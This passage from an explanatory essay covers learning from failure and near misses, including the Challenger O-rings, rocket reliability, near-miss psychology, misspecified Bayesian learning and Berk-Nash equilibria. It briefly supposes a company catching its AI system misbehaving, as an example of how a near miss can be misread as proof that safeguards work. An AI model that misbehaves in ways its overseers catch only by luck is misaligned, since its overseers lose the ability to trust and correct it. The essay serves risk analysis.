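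Model B can also be too optimistic. It assumes that a system fails as soon as it passes its limit, so surviving a step proves the limit lies further on. Décamps and colleagues mention other economists' models in which the catastrophe comes some time after the system passes its limit unnoticed. Similarly, the thread of the nut on Flight 261 could be wearing too fast for years while every flight landed safely.

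### The case for learning by trial

Organizations should still sometimes go beyond what they have already done. Some hazards appear only in the complete system under real conditions, and an organization that waited for certainty would never build anything new. Rockets became safer largely through use. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999. In the programs they examined, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. They attribute this to a policy of removing each unforeseen cause of failure as soon as it appeared. After the Thor rocket failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, engineers replaced its unreliable components to make the safer Delta.

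These rockets improved through their failures, and statistical studies have tried to measure how much organizations learn from failure. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes research by Vinit Desai and Peter Madsen, which found that organizations that launch spacecraft learn more from failure than from success and forget the lessons of success sooner. But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the usual method in this field, because the method produced strong evidence of learning when applied to simulated data that contained no learning. The rocket engineers have a better argument that they learned from failure, because they could often name the fault they had removed.

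Hamlin (2011) found that the shuttle's risk fell in steps, although Benjamin and colleagues fit it with the same smooth curve as the other rockets. Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* is the NASA analysis that supplied their retrospective estimates. The risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed its main sources. The large improvements came after Challenger and Columbia. Hamlin also found that the risk could increase when NASA traded safety margin for performance, as Starbuck and Milliken's theory would predict.

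Airlines extended the range of twin-engine jets with much better control over their trials. If one engine stops, the plane must reach an airport on the other, so regulators once kept these planes within 60 minutes of an airport. They later allowed 120 minutes, then 180, and in some cases 207. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an American airline generally needed a year's experience with a particular airplane before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year before 180. Defense Daily reports that flying 180 minutes away also required an engine shutdown rate of no more than 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours.

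At that rate, the remaining engine has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of stopping during a one-hour diversion and 1 in 17,000 during a three-hour one. Regulators could therefore estimate the risk of a longer limit before granting it. They were using something like Model A, with a rate measured over many engine hours, and they could learn from a single shutdown, usually without anyone dying. The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, so it would greatly underestimate the risk if contaminated fuel or the same maintenance error stopped both.

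Developers of self-driving cars have a formal version of the staged trial. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping," in which a company limits exposure early on and uses its record of safe operation to support firmer predictions. When the company changes the software, it can carry the old record over only if it makes a further assumption, such as that the change was an improvement. It then has to defend carrying the record over, which developers usually take for granted when they fine-tune a model.

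The shuttle program had few of these protections. Every flight carried a crew, so NASA could not accept losses as a way to learn, as the builders of uncrewed rockets had. It also kept flying before it had removed the cause of the O-ring damage. Its earlier flights were a poor guide to Challenger's last, because the O-rings were 22 degrees colder at that launch than at any before it.

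## Does partial damage show that a safety margin exists?

The crane operators knew only that their cable had held. NASA knew more about its O-rings, because engineers could recover the boosters and measure how deeply hot gas had eroded the rubber. Officials used those measurements to work out how much margin was left.

When officials were deciding whether Challenger could fly, they looked at an O-ring that had eroded during the cold launch of January 1985. The erosion had reached one third of the radius of the rubber cord. In an experiment, engineers had cut into a ring and found that it failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. It seemed that a ring could erode three times as deeply as this one had before failing, so the officials claimed "a safety factor of three."

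Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, objected that this misused the engineering term "safety factor". Engineers designing a bridge to carry a certain load without cracking may choose materials that can bear three times that load, to allow for unexpectedly heavy traffic or a flaw in the steel. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing, and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode either, so the erosion was a clue that something was wrong.

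When a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through, the other two thirds still carries the load. Feynman's claim that such a bridge has "no safety factor at all" is therefore too strong if it means that no strength is left. His better argument is that the designers expected no crack, so they don't know why this one stopped where it did and can't say where another would stop.

Erosion depth also measured only one of the ways a ring could fail. Gas had already blown past some of the rings, which showed that a ring could fail after losing only part of its rubber, or none. A ring too cold and stiff to close the gap in time could have no safety margin even if none of its rubber had eroded.

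### How much the damage varies

Erosion varied a good deal from one ring to another, so a factor of three was not comforting. Feynman recalls in *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (1988) learning that one or two seals in five leaked, and only some of the time. He concluded that the leaks were a matter of chance that NASA did not control.

NASA had a mathematical model that seemed to predict the erosion. It first calculated how much heat a jet of gas would deliver where it struck the rubber, which was reasonable physics. To estimate erosion from that heat, the modelers used a formula suggested by data on a similar material, in which erosion rises as the 0.58 power of the heat. They chose 0.58 because it fitted the data best. They then adjusted other numbers until the model agreed with the erosion on the rings, so this agreement was not an independent test.

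By this formula, doubling the heat increases erosion by only about 50%, and tripling the erosion would take more than six times the heat. But Feynman wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer." Some data points were twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high, so a ring could lose twice the predicted amount of rubber without any extra heat, and about three times that amount if the heat also doubled. The heat was itself hard to predict, because the strength of the jet depended on holes in the putty.

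A simple calculation shows how much the scatter matters. Suppose that damage follows a lognormal distribution around the fitted value, meaning that the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. Damage is then as likely to be more than twice the fitted value as less than half of it. If one standard deviation multiplies or divides the damage by a factor s, then

chance of at least three times the fitted damage = 1 − Φ(ln 3 / ln s),

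where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for real O-rings.

| One standard deviation (s) | Chance that one damaged ring reaches three times the fitted value | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | About 1 in a billion | About 1 in 100 million |
| Factor of 1.41 | About 1 in 1,300 | 0.8% |
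| Factor of 2 | 5.6% | 44% |

The margin is a factor of three in every row, but the risk ranges from negligible to alarming. Feynman's description of the data could fit either of the lower rows. s was about 2 if points twice as high as the curve were ordinary, or about 1.41 if only a few points in a hundred were off by a factor of two in either direction. Neither value includes the uncertainty about the jet.

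These calculations also assume that engineers know the typical damage. If they compare the next ring with a single earlier one, that earlier ring may have had unusually little damage. When s is 2, the chance that the next ring suffers at least three times as much damage as the last is about 13%. The one-in-a-billion figure in the top row is also uncertain, because it depends on the bell curve still holding six standard deviations from its center. Data from a few dozen rings might be enough to estimate that s is about 1.2, but not to check the curve that far out.

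### Near misses recorded as successes

People can also draw false comfort from partial damage without calculating any margin, by recording the flight as a success. Suppose a sound joint shows damage on 5% of flights and almost never fails, while a weak joint shows damage without failing on 50% of flights and fails on another 5%. A shuttle now returns safely with a damaged ring. A safe return is almost certain with a sound joint and 95% likely with a weak one, so an observer who records only the return should become slightly more confident that the joint is sound. But the damage is ten times as likely with a weak joint, so an observer who records it should become more confident that the joint is weak.

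Feynman used similar reasoning against NASA's management, which put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. He argued that engineers would see only perfect flights if the risk were that low, whereas a much higher risk would produce the kind of troubles and near failures NASA had seen.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as successes. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent failure. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The ratings were similar for a near miss and a success, but significantly different for a failure. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a similar result among pilots, who judged fictional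 pilots much the same whether their flights involved close calls or were uneventful.

These ratings are partly defensible. The fictional pilots all took off into the same conditions, so it is fair to rate those who had a close call the same as those who had a comfortable flight, and harder to justify rating those who crashed lower. But a close call also shows how dangerous the conditions were, and the pilots who read about one seem to have made little use of that information.

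Dillon and Tinsley also found in experiments that people who knew of near misses chose the riskier option more readily. In one experiment, all the participants received data about failures, but only some read a final paragraph about near misses. Another was a simulation with payoffs, in which students entered each day's operations and could see estimates of wheel damage.

They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association, while the estimate comes from applying rules. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) instead attributes the risky choices to base-rate neglect, giving too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such cases end badly. On either explanation, the argument about reasonable updates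 doesn't describe these people, because it applies to people who update correctly under a wrong model. It fits the O-ring officials somewhat better, since they at least had a calculation to support their confidence.

A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people with different levels of expertise about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Those who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions.

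Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes resilient near misses from vulnerable ones. If a chance pattern of trees stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owners may conclude that the house is safe where it stands (a resilient near miss) or that only the trees saved it (a vulnerable one). People are more likely to draw the second conclusion when they are told about the harm that nearly occurred. Similarly, a company that catches its AI system misbehaving may treat the catch as proof that its safeguards work, or may conclude that it caught the problem only by luck.

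Neither interpretation is always right, because a near miss can tell people both how often trouble arises and how well their defenses cope with it. Suppose engineers think that a primary seal fails on 5% of flights and that its backup has a 50% chance of holding, which makes the risk of disaster 2.5% per flight. On the next flight, the primary fails and the backup holds. If their 5% estimate carried about as much weight as twenty flights of experience, they should raise it to 9.5%. If they knew almost nothing about the backup, they should lower its estimated chance of failing from 50% to 33%. Their estimate of the overall risk then rises to 3.2%, even though the backup held. But if they already knew from long experience that the primary failed on half of all flights, they would revise only their estimate for the backup, and the overall risk would fall from 25% to 17%. A near miss is more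 reassuring when people expected the trouble but were unsure about the defense.

Earthquakes raise a similar difficulty. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research finding that, after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, residents whose homes had escaped serious damage tended to expect little harm from later shocks. They had some reason to, since aftershocks are usually weaker than the main earthquake. But the earthquake may have weakened their homes without leaving visible damage.

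Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a hazard, and behavior in real storms can differ. Dillon cites a study of Hurricane Bertha, which prompted evacuations in South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuations had only a minor effect on people's decisions about leaving. Evidence from airlines gives more support to the laboratory findings. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved their safety procedures after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only when the signs of major risk were obvious. Even so, Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, thinks airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry.

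NASA had a group that took small failures seriously. An independent team tested the shuttle's flight software as a skeptical customer would. When the team found an error, programmers carefully studied its cause, even though the error had endangered nobody. Feynman reports that the team had found such unexpected errors only about six times, and he saw no sign that standards were slipping in the software group.

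### When engineers can tolerate a crack

Feynman found that standards had slipped for the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pumps kept cracking. NASA seems to have started with a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation. Under that rule, to certify an engine for a given running time, engineers had to run two samples for twice that time without a failure. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure.

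The earliest cracks were found after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Feynman thought that a safety factor of two should mean running an engine for only half as long as the samples that failed early, which would have set the limit below 700 seconds. NASA set it at 1,375. Defenders of that limit pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and said that halving that time would have given an even higher limit. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The earliest cracks could also have started well before 1,375 seconds, because the last inspection that found none was at 1,100, and later experiments found cracks at 1,150.

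NASA then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. By this definition no engine had ever failed, even though about two thirds of the blade sets that had run past 1,375 seconds had cracked. NASA now treated cracks as a maintenance problem. Because a crack takes time to grow, mechanics could inspect the blades, replace any that had cracked, and assume the rest would last another mission.

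Feynman admitted that this might be true. The evidence for it was that three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, none of which broke. But three runs are very little evidence. By the rule of succession, the chance that a blade will break in a fourth run of the same length is 1 in 5.

Aircraft engineers make much the same argument with better evidence. In damage-tolerant design, they assume that a part will crack and schedule inspections so that someone finds the crack before it becomes dangerous. To set the schedule, they measure how fast cracks grow in the material under realistic loads and test how long a crack can get before the part breaks. Suppose a crack takes 10,000 flights to grow from the smallest size inspectors can see to the size at which the part breaks. Inspecting every 3,000 flights gives them at least three chances to find it. If each inspection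 has a 90% chance of success and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the crack every time is at most 1 in 1,000.

A small crack is then a legitimate reason for confidence, because engineers know roughly how long the part will last. But if some cracks grow three times as fast, inspectors may get only one chance to find them, and the risk of a miss rises to 1 in 10, so engineers need to know how much growth rates vary as well as the average. They also need a record of how the damage is growing, which the airline in Dekker's account of Flight 261 did not have.

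According to Feynman, the FAA was considering whether to give engine makers credit for the time between the first crack and a fracture. It would do so only if they had thoroughly tested the materials and carefully analyzed that time, using known models within a known range of experience. He wrote that the shuttle's engines met none of these conditions. NASA had designed and assembled the whole engine at once, with relatively little study of its materials and parts beforehand. Its engineers still didn't know how long a cracked blade would last or how that time depended on the power level, and testing complete engines to find out was extremely expensive.

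The O-rings fitted the method even less well than the turbine blades. A crack in an aircraft can grow over thousands of flights, which gives inspectors time to find it, but an O-ring could go from undamaged to badly eroded during a single launch. Engineers could examine it only after the boosters had come back, so they could not use an inspection to stop the erosion on the next flight before it went too far.

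## Where does correct updating lead when every available hypothesis is wrong?

NASA's engineers explained each new case of O-ring damage by causes they already knew about, and Bayes' rule would not have led them to a cause they had never considered. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, as data accumulate, belief concentrates on the hypotheses that are closest to the truth in one particular sense, even if they are far from it.

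### Berk's theorem

Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts data drawn from the true process. If q(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and p(y | θ) is its probability under a hypothesis θ, then

KL(θ) = average of ln[q(y) / p(y | θ)],

where the average is over observations from the true process. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and large if it makes common events seem improbable. For a coin whose true chance of heads is h, a hypothesis that puts the chance at θ has

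KL(θ) = h ln(h/θ) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − θ)).

Esponda and Pouzo present Berk's result in a form that shows how quickly belief moves. Take any closed set C of hypotheses that contains none of the best-fitting ones. After t observations,

belief in C ≤ L × e^(−t(ρ − εₜ)).

Here ρ is the gap between the smallest KL divergence in C and the smallest in the whole model class, L is a constant, and εₜ is an error that shrinks to zero. Belief in C therefore falls exponentially, and faster when the hypotheses in C fit worse.

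The theorem requires independent observations from an unchanging process that the observer's actions do not affect. The hypotheses must form a closed and bounded set, and similar hypotheses must make similar predictions. None may assign an observation a probability enormously higher or lower than its true one. The observer must also initially assign some probability to the neighborhood of every hypothesis. Statisticians have since relaxed some of these conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, and Esponda and Pouzo cite an extension to observations that depend on one another.

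Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, which adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. By the law of large numbers, the average amount added converges to its expected value, which is the difference between the two KL divergences. If one hypothesis has a divergence smaller by d, the odds in its favor after t observations grow roughly like e^(td). The observer's starting odds matter less and less, as long as neither hypothesis started with zero probability.

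Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a fair coin and an observer who considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the observer starts with equal belief in all four and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses.

| Hypothesis | KL divergence from the fair coin | Odds in favor of 0.6 after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | About 230,000 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | About 800 to 1 |
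| 0.6 | 0.020 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | About 2 × 10²¹ to 1 |

The observer is now practically certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The coin still lands heads half the time, but each further batch of tosses usually makes the observer more certain of 60%. This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, and 60% keeps fitting the tosses better than the others do. Dropping the prior would not help. Esponda and Pouzo note that maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian method of choosing the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, ends up selecting the same one.

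The observer's belief may also never settle. Suppose the coin is fair, but the observer considers only two possible chances of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, which fit the coin equally well. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. Over time, that lead swings arbitrarily far in both directions, so the observer keeps moving between near-certainty that the coin favors heads and near-certainty that it favors tails. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that the observer is more than 98% sure of one or the other.

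### Drift that an outsider can predict

None of this feels like drift to the observer. Anyone who follows Bayes' rule should expect the next observation to produce no change in belief on average:

average of P(H | next observation) = P(H).

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. The safety officer in the earlier example gave even odds to accident rates of 1% and 10% per release, so the officer's estimated risk starts at 5.5%. A quiet release, which the officer gives a 94.5% chance, would lower the estimate to 5.3%. An accident, which the officer gives a 5.5% chance, would raise it to 9.2%. The fall and the rise cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

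The officer can therefore be almost sure that alarm will fall and still be updating correctly. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, makes this point about beliefs in general, but adds that people should never see more than a 1 in x chance that their confidence in something will grow by a factor of x. This limit also applies to falling alarm, because it means growing confidence in safety. Someone who gives a danger a 50% chance should see at most a 56% chance of ever dropping to 10%, since their confidence in safety would have to grow by a factor of 1.8. Someone who starts at 10% can be up to 91% sure of reaching 1%.

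Carlsmith infers that people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to grow calmer as evidence comes in, but there are exceptions. For example, a boater may be fairly sure there is a waterfall ahead but think it is probably small. The boater also knows that a sign on the bank will say "No waterfall" if there is none. The boater should expect to pass the place where the sign would be without seeing one, become more worried, and relax only later.

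All these averages use the observer's own probabilities. Under the true probabilities, belief can drift in a predictable direction. Suppose an observer of the fair coin gives equal weight to 0.3 and 0.6 as the chance of heads. Heads would raise belief in 0.6 to 67%, and tails would lower it to 36%. The observer expects heads 45% of the time, so by the observer's reckoning the average belief after the toss is still 50%. But heads comes up half the time, so the true average is 51.5%. Someone who knows the coin is fair can predict that belief in 0.6 will rise by an average of 1.5 percentage points on the next toss and will eventually approach certainty.

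Ellis and Spiegler (2024) describe the same contrast in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*. A Bayesian outsider who has the same prior but uses all the information correctly expects the misspecified learner's beliefs to violate the martingale property, while the learner expects them to satisfy it because she does not question her model. Joseph Doob's theorem that a Bayesian's beliefs will converge does not help her either, because, as Esponda and Pouzo explain, the guarantee holds under her own probabilities and the data come from a different distribution.

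Ellis and Spiegler show that questioning her assumptions, which might help, can also fail. Their main model concerns researchers who need a convenient assumption to interpret their data, for example that schools assigned pupils to large and small classes at random. Before each study they check how plausible the assumption is and skip the study if it seems too far-fetched. Otherwise, they treat the assumption as exactly true. In most of the cases Ellis and Spiegler focus on, these researchers still end up certain of a wrong answer.

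Outsiders who notice a drift afterward can't conclude that the observer's hypotheses left out the truth. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, studied professional forecasts of American interest rates, whose errors follow patterns that economists had often taken as signs of irrationality. They reproduced the patterns with simulated forecasters who followed Bayes' rule. In a further simulation, the forecasters had the right model class but started with beliefs centered in the wrong place. After 70 years of data they were still far from the truth, because quarterly movements in interest rates carry little information about the long run. Learning would be much faster for something that repeats regularly, such as the seasons.

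### Twenty quiet releases

Suppose the safety officer now sees twenty releases in a row without an accident. That record has a probability of 82% if the accident rate is 1% and 12% if it is 10%, so the odds in favor of the low rate rise to 6.7 to 1. The estimated risk at the next release falls from 5.5% to about 2.2%.

The company plans to let the product run without supervision from the twenty-first release. A colleague also considers the possibility that this might expose a hazard that is absent until then and causes an accident half the time afterward. The colleague gives this delayed hazard a prior probability of 5% and splits the other 95% equally between the two constant rates. Both people see the same releases.

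| Quiet releases so far | Colleague's belief in the delayed hazard | Officer's estimate for the next release | Colleague's estimate for the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 19 | 9.9% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 7.0% |

For the first twenty releases, the colleague is slightly calmer than the officer. Then the colleague's estimate more than triples, although nothing has gone wrong. The colleague's belief in the delayed hazard has doubled over those twenty releases, because they were certain to be quiet if that hypothesis was true. Most of the increase comes from the 10% rate, which the quiet record has made much less credible. If the 1% rate had been the only alternative, the same record would have raised the probability of the delayed hazard only from 5% to 6%.

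The jump depends on the colleague having a reason to pick out the twenty-first release. Suppose the colleague instead thought the hazard equally likely to begin at any of the hundred releases from the twenty-first to the hundred-and-twentieth. The estimate for the twenty-first would then be 2.0%, a little below the officer's. The colleague would still think there was about a 10% chance that the hazard was coming but, without knowing what would bring it on, would have no particular reason to stop the next release.

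If the hazard is real, the true risk is 50%, but an accident on the twenty-first release will raise the officer's estimate only to 6.4%. Even a long series of accidents could not push it above 10%, because none of the officer's hypotheses has a higher accident rate.

### A prior that includes everything

Giving some probability to every possibility and letting the evidence decide would at least prevent a prior of exactly zero, so the officer's mistake may seem easy for a sensible person to avoid.

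A prior close to zero is not much better when the danger comes early. Suppose the officer gives the delayed hazard a probability of one in a million. Twenty quiet releases raise this to about two in a million, which adds only about one in a million to the estimated risk at the next release. If the hazard then appears, the officer must see seven accidents in a row before thinking the delayed hazard more likely than not. The officer's model class included the truth from the start, and the officer would find it in the long run, but the company may not survive that long.

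The officer also cannot give every possibility a substantial probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. To learn from the past at all, the officer has to favor some patterns of danger over others. If the officer assumed that each release had its own accident rate, unrelated to the others, any pattern would be possible, but no record, however long, would help predict the next release.

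*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) shows that even infinite data may not correct a prior that seems to leave nothing out. If each observation has a finite number of possible results, as with a coin or a die, belief converges on the truth unless the prior excludes it. With infinitely many possible results, such as counts with no upper limit, this can fail. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gave positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth and still led the observer to become certain of something else. In a technical sense from topology, belief fails to converge on the truth for most combinations of a prior and a truth.

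Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior. So Diaconis and Freedman produced examples from priors that practicing Bayesians had recommended. In one, the estimate of a distribution's center swings forever between two wrong values, even though the ordinary average of the data would converge to the right one. They warn that in problems with very many parameters "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have."

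*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives a simpler case. An analyst has a rough guess about how some measurements are distributed and wants to learn from the data how much to trust it. The analyst's model implies that exact values will keep repeating unless the guess deserves a great deal of trust, but measurements on a continuous scale practically never repeat. The lack of repeats therefore counts as ever stronger support for the guess, even though there would be no repeats if the guess were bad. Under some priors on the degree of trust, the analyst's belief settles on the original guess whatever the measurements are, though it settles on the truth under others that give very high trust much less probability.

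The analyst's prior included hypotheses as close as anyone liked to any distribution in an ordinary sense, but not in KL divergence. A classic result by the statistician Lorraine Schwartz guarantees that belief will reach the truth if the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses within every KL distance of the truth, however small.

These examples are not a reason to give up on priors in general. Diaconis and Freedman accept that people who really have a sharply defined prior should use it, and that in smooth problems with few parameters the data outweigh the prior's details. The officer's problem is of this simple kind if the accident rate is constant, but it becomes hard if the rate can change between releases in ways nobody has specified.

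### How wrong is the best fit?

Berk's theorem identifies the hypothesis on which belief will settle and doesn't limit how wrong that hypothesis can be. But if the officer's candidates were 1.9% and 10% and the true rate were 2%, belief would settle on 1.9%, and the error probably wouldn't harm any decision. Every practical model leaves something out, and many still work well.

Whether the error matters depends partly on what people want to know. Ellis and Spiegler describe a researcher who observes the sum of two unknown quantities, plus some noise, and estimates each by treating the other as known. In the long run she gets the sum right but becomes completely confident of a wrong value for each part. This isn't a problem if she only needs to predict the sum. A company's low accident rate is similarly ambiguous, since it may mean that faults are rare or that safeguards catch nearly all of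 them. Both explanations predict the same rate while the safeguards remain, but removing a safeguard is much riskier if the second is true.

KL divergence also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. Suppose a plant has a minor incident in 30% of weeks and, independently, a disaster in 0.1% of weeks. The managers consider two hypotheses. The first has the correct rate of minor incidents but puts the weekly chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low. The second has the correct rate of disasters but expects minor incidents in 40% of weeks. The first has a KL divergence of 0.004 and the second 0.022, so the managers' belief will settle on the first. Each disaster multiplies the odds by 100 in favor of the second hypothesis. But a thousand weeks pass between disasters on average, and in that time the minor incidents typically multiply the odds by about two billion in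 favor of the first.

The officer can also end up too alarmed. With candidates of 1% and 10%, the officer will settle on 1% if the true rate is constant and below about 4%, and on 10% if it is higher. If the true rate is 3%, the officer ends up estimating a third of the real risk. If it is 5%, the officer estimates twice the real risk and may hold back a product that is safer than it seems. Farmer and colleagues also found errors in both directions. Their simulated forecasters reacted too little to news if they began by expecting movements in interest rates to fade too quickly, and too much if they began by expecting them to fade too slowly.

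The officer's two hypotheses leave out repairs as well as delayed hazards. Suppose the first release ends in an accident, and the company finds the cause and removes it completely. Because both hypotheses assume a constant rate, the repair doesn't lower the officer's estimate. The officer still needs the usual 24 or so quiet releases to undo the effect of the accident, even though the danger is already gone.

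## What if the observer's own decisions shape the evidence?

Berk's theorem applies to observers like the safety officer, who watched releases without influencing them. People in charge of a dangerous system usually affect what they observe, because their beliefs guide their actions and their actions determine what evidence they see next. NASA's stronger leak test led to more damaged O-rings, and an airline that checks a part for wear less often has fewer measurements to learn from.

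Economists study the equilibria of this loop, the points where people act on their beliefs and the results give them no reason to change their beliefs or actions.

### Errors about actions nobody tries

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes an equilibrium in which people can hold false beliefs forever. In such an equilibrium, each person's strategy is a best response to what that person believes the others will do. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while everyone keeps to their strategies, but may be wrong about what would happen if someone did something else. Since nobody does, nobody sees anything that contradicts the false beliefs.

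A single decision-maker can get stuck in the same way. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) gives the example of a central bank that can let its currency float or peg it to the dollar. Pegging makes an economic boom more likely but may provoke a speculative attack. The true chance of an attack on the pegged currency is 10%, and the bank thinks it is either 10% or 90%. If the bank starts out confident enough that it is 90%, it lets the currency float. Nobody attacks a floating currency, so the bank learns nothing about attacks on a pegged one. It therefore floats the currency forever, even though pegging would be worth 1.15 per period on average and floating is worth only 0.5.

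The bank considered the true figure from the start, but never collected the data that would have supported it. (It also misjudges how often booms occur, but a bank without that error could get stuck too.) Its mistake about the figure makes it too cautious. A factory could be not cautious enough if its managers never audit the night shift because they are sure an audit would find nothing.

The economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data may not hold once a government changes its policy. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) attribute this problem to false beliefs about untried actions.

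### Errors about what people do see

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to people whose model class leaves out the truth. Their equilibrium requires a belief and a set of actions that meet two conditions:

1. Every action people take is the best one available, given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to the best-fitting hypotheses, meaning those with the smallest KL divergence from the data that these actions produce.

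If people take several actions, the divergence is an average weighted by how often they take each one. Actions they never take have no weight, so the second condition doesn't restrict beliefs about them, except that the beliefs must come from the model class. If the model class includes the truth, the best-fitting hypotheses correctly predict everything people observe, so a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. Otherwise, people can be wrong even about things they see repeatedly.

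For example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines that start too low and fall too gently to fit both averages. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 about 97% of the time and 10 otherwise.

| Price | Sales the seller expects | True average sales | Revenue the seller expects | True average revenue |
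|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |

The seller thinks the two prices are equally good, although the low one brings in more than three times as much. More experience won't correct this, because the seller already tries both prices repeatedly. The best-fitting line stays close to sales at the low price, which make up most of the data, and badly mispredicts sales at the high one.

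### A team that inspects too little

In their later survey, Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who overrates his own ability while trying to learn how much effort pays. It is a special case of a model in Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*. The same mathematics can describe a safety team if we replace ability with a product's built-in safety, b, and effort with the amount of inspection, a:

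safety result = (b + a) × e + noise.

Here e is effectiveness, or how much each unit of protection achieves in use. An amount a of inspection costs a²/2, and the team wants the best average result after subtracting that cost. Increasing a improves the result at a rate of e and raises the cost at a rate of a, so the best choice is a = e.

In truth b and e are both 1, so the ideal amount of inspection is 1. The team correctly begins with e = 1 but is certain that b = 2. It inspects at the ideal level, expects an average result of 3, and gets 2. Since it has no doubts about the product's built-in safety, it decides that protection must be less effective than it thought. The best-fitting e is the one that makes the team's prediction equal the true average:

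(2 + a) × e = (1 + a) × 1, so e = (1 + a)/(2 + a).

With a = 1, this gives e = 0.667, so the team cuts inspection to 0.667. It expects the cut to make results somewhat worse, but they worsen by more than that, so it lowers its estimate of e again. The figures below assume that the team keeps each level of inspection long enough for the noise to average out, then fits e to the latest results.

| Round | Inspection | Result the team expects | Average result | New estimate of effectiveness |
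|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 1.621 | 1.619 | 0.618 |
| Eventually | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 |

Inspection settles where a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), which gives a = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Both conditions for a Berk-Nash equilibrium now hold, and the team's predictions match its average results exactly. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the noise will also match the team's expectations. If someone in this position subtracts the predictions from the results, the remaining errors will have exactly the distribution they expected.

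The team's hypotheses still exclude the true value, b = 1. But the resting point is also self-confirming as defined in *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023), because one of those hypotheses predicts exactly what the team observes. The team is now wrong only about levels of inspection it doesn't use. It thinks each extra unit of inspection would improve results by 0.618, when the true improvement would be 1.

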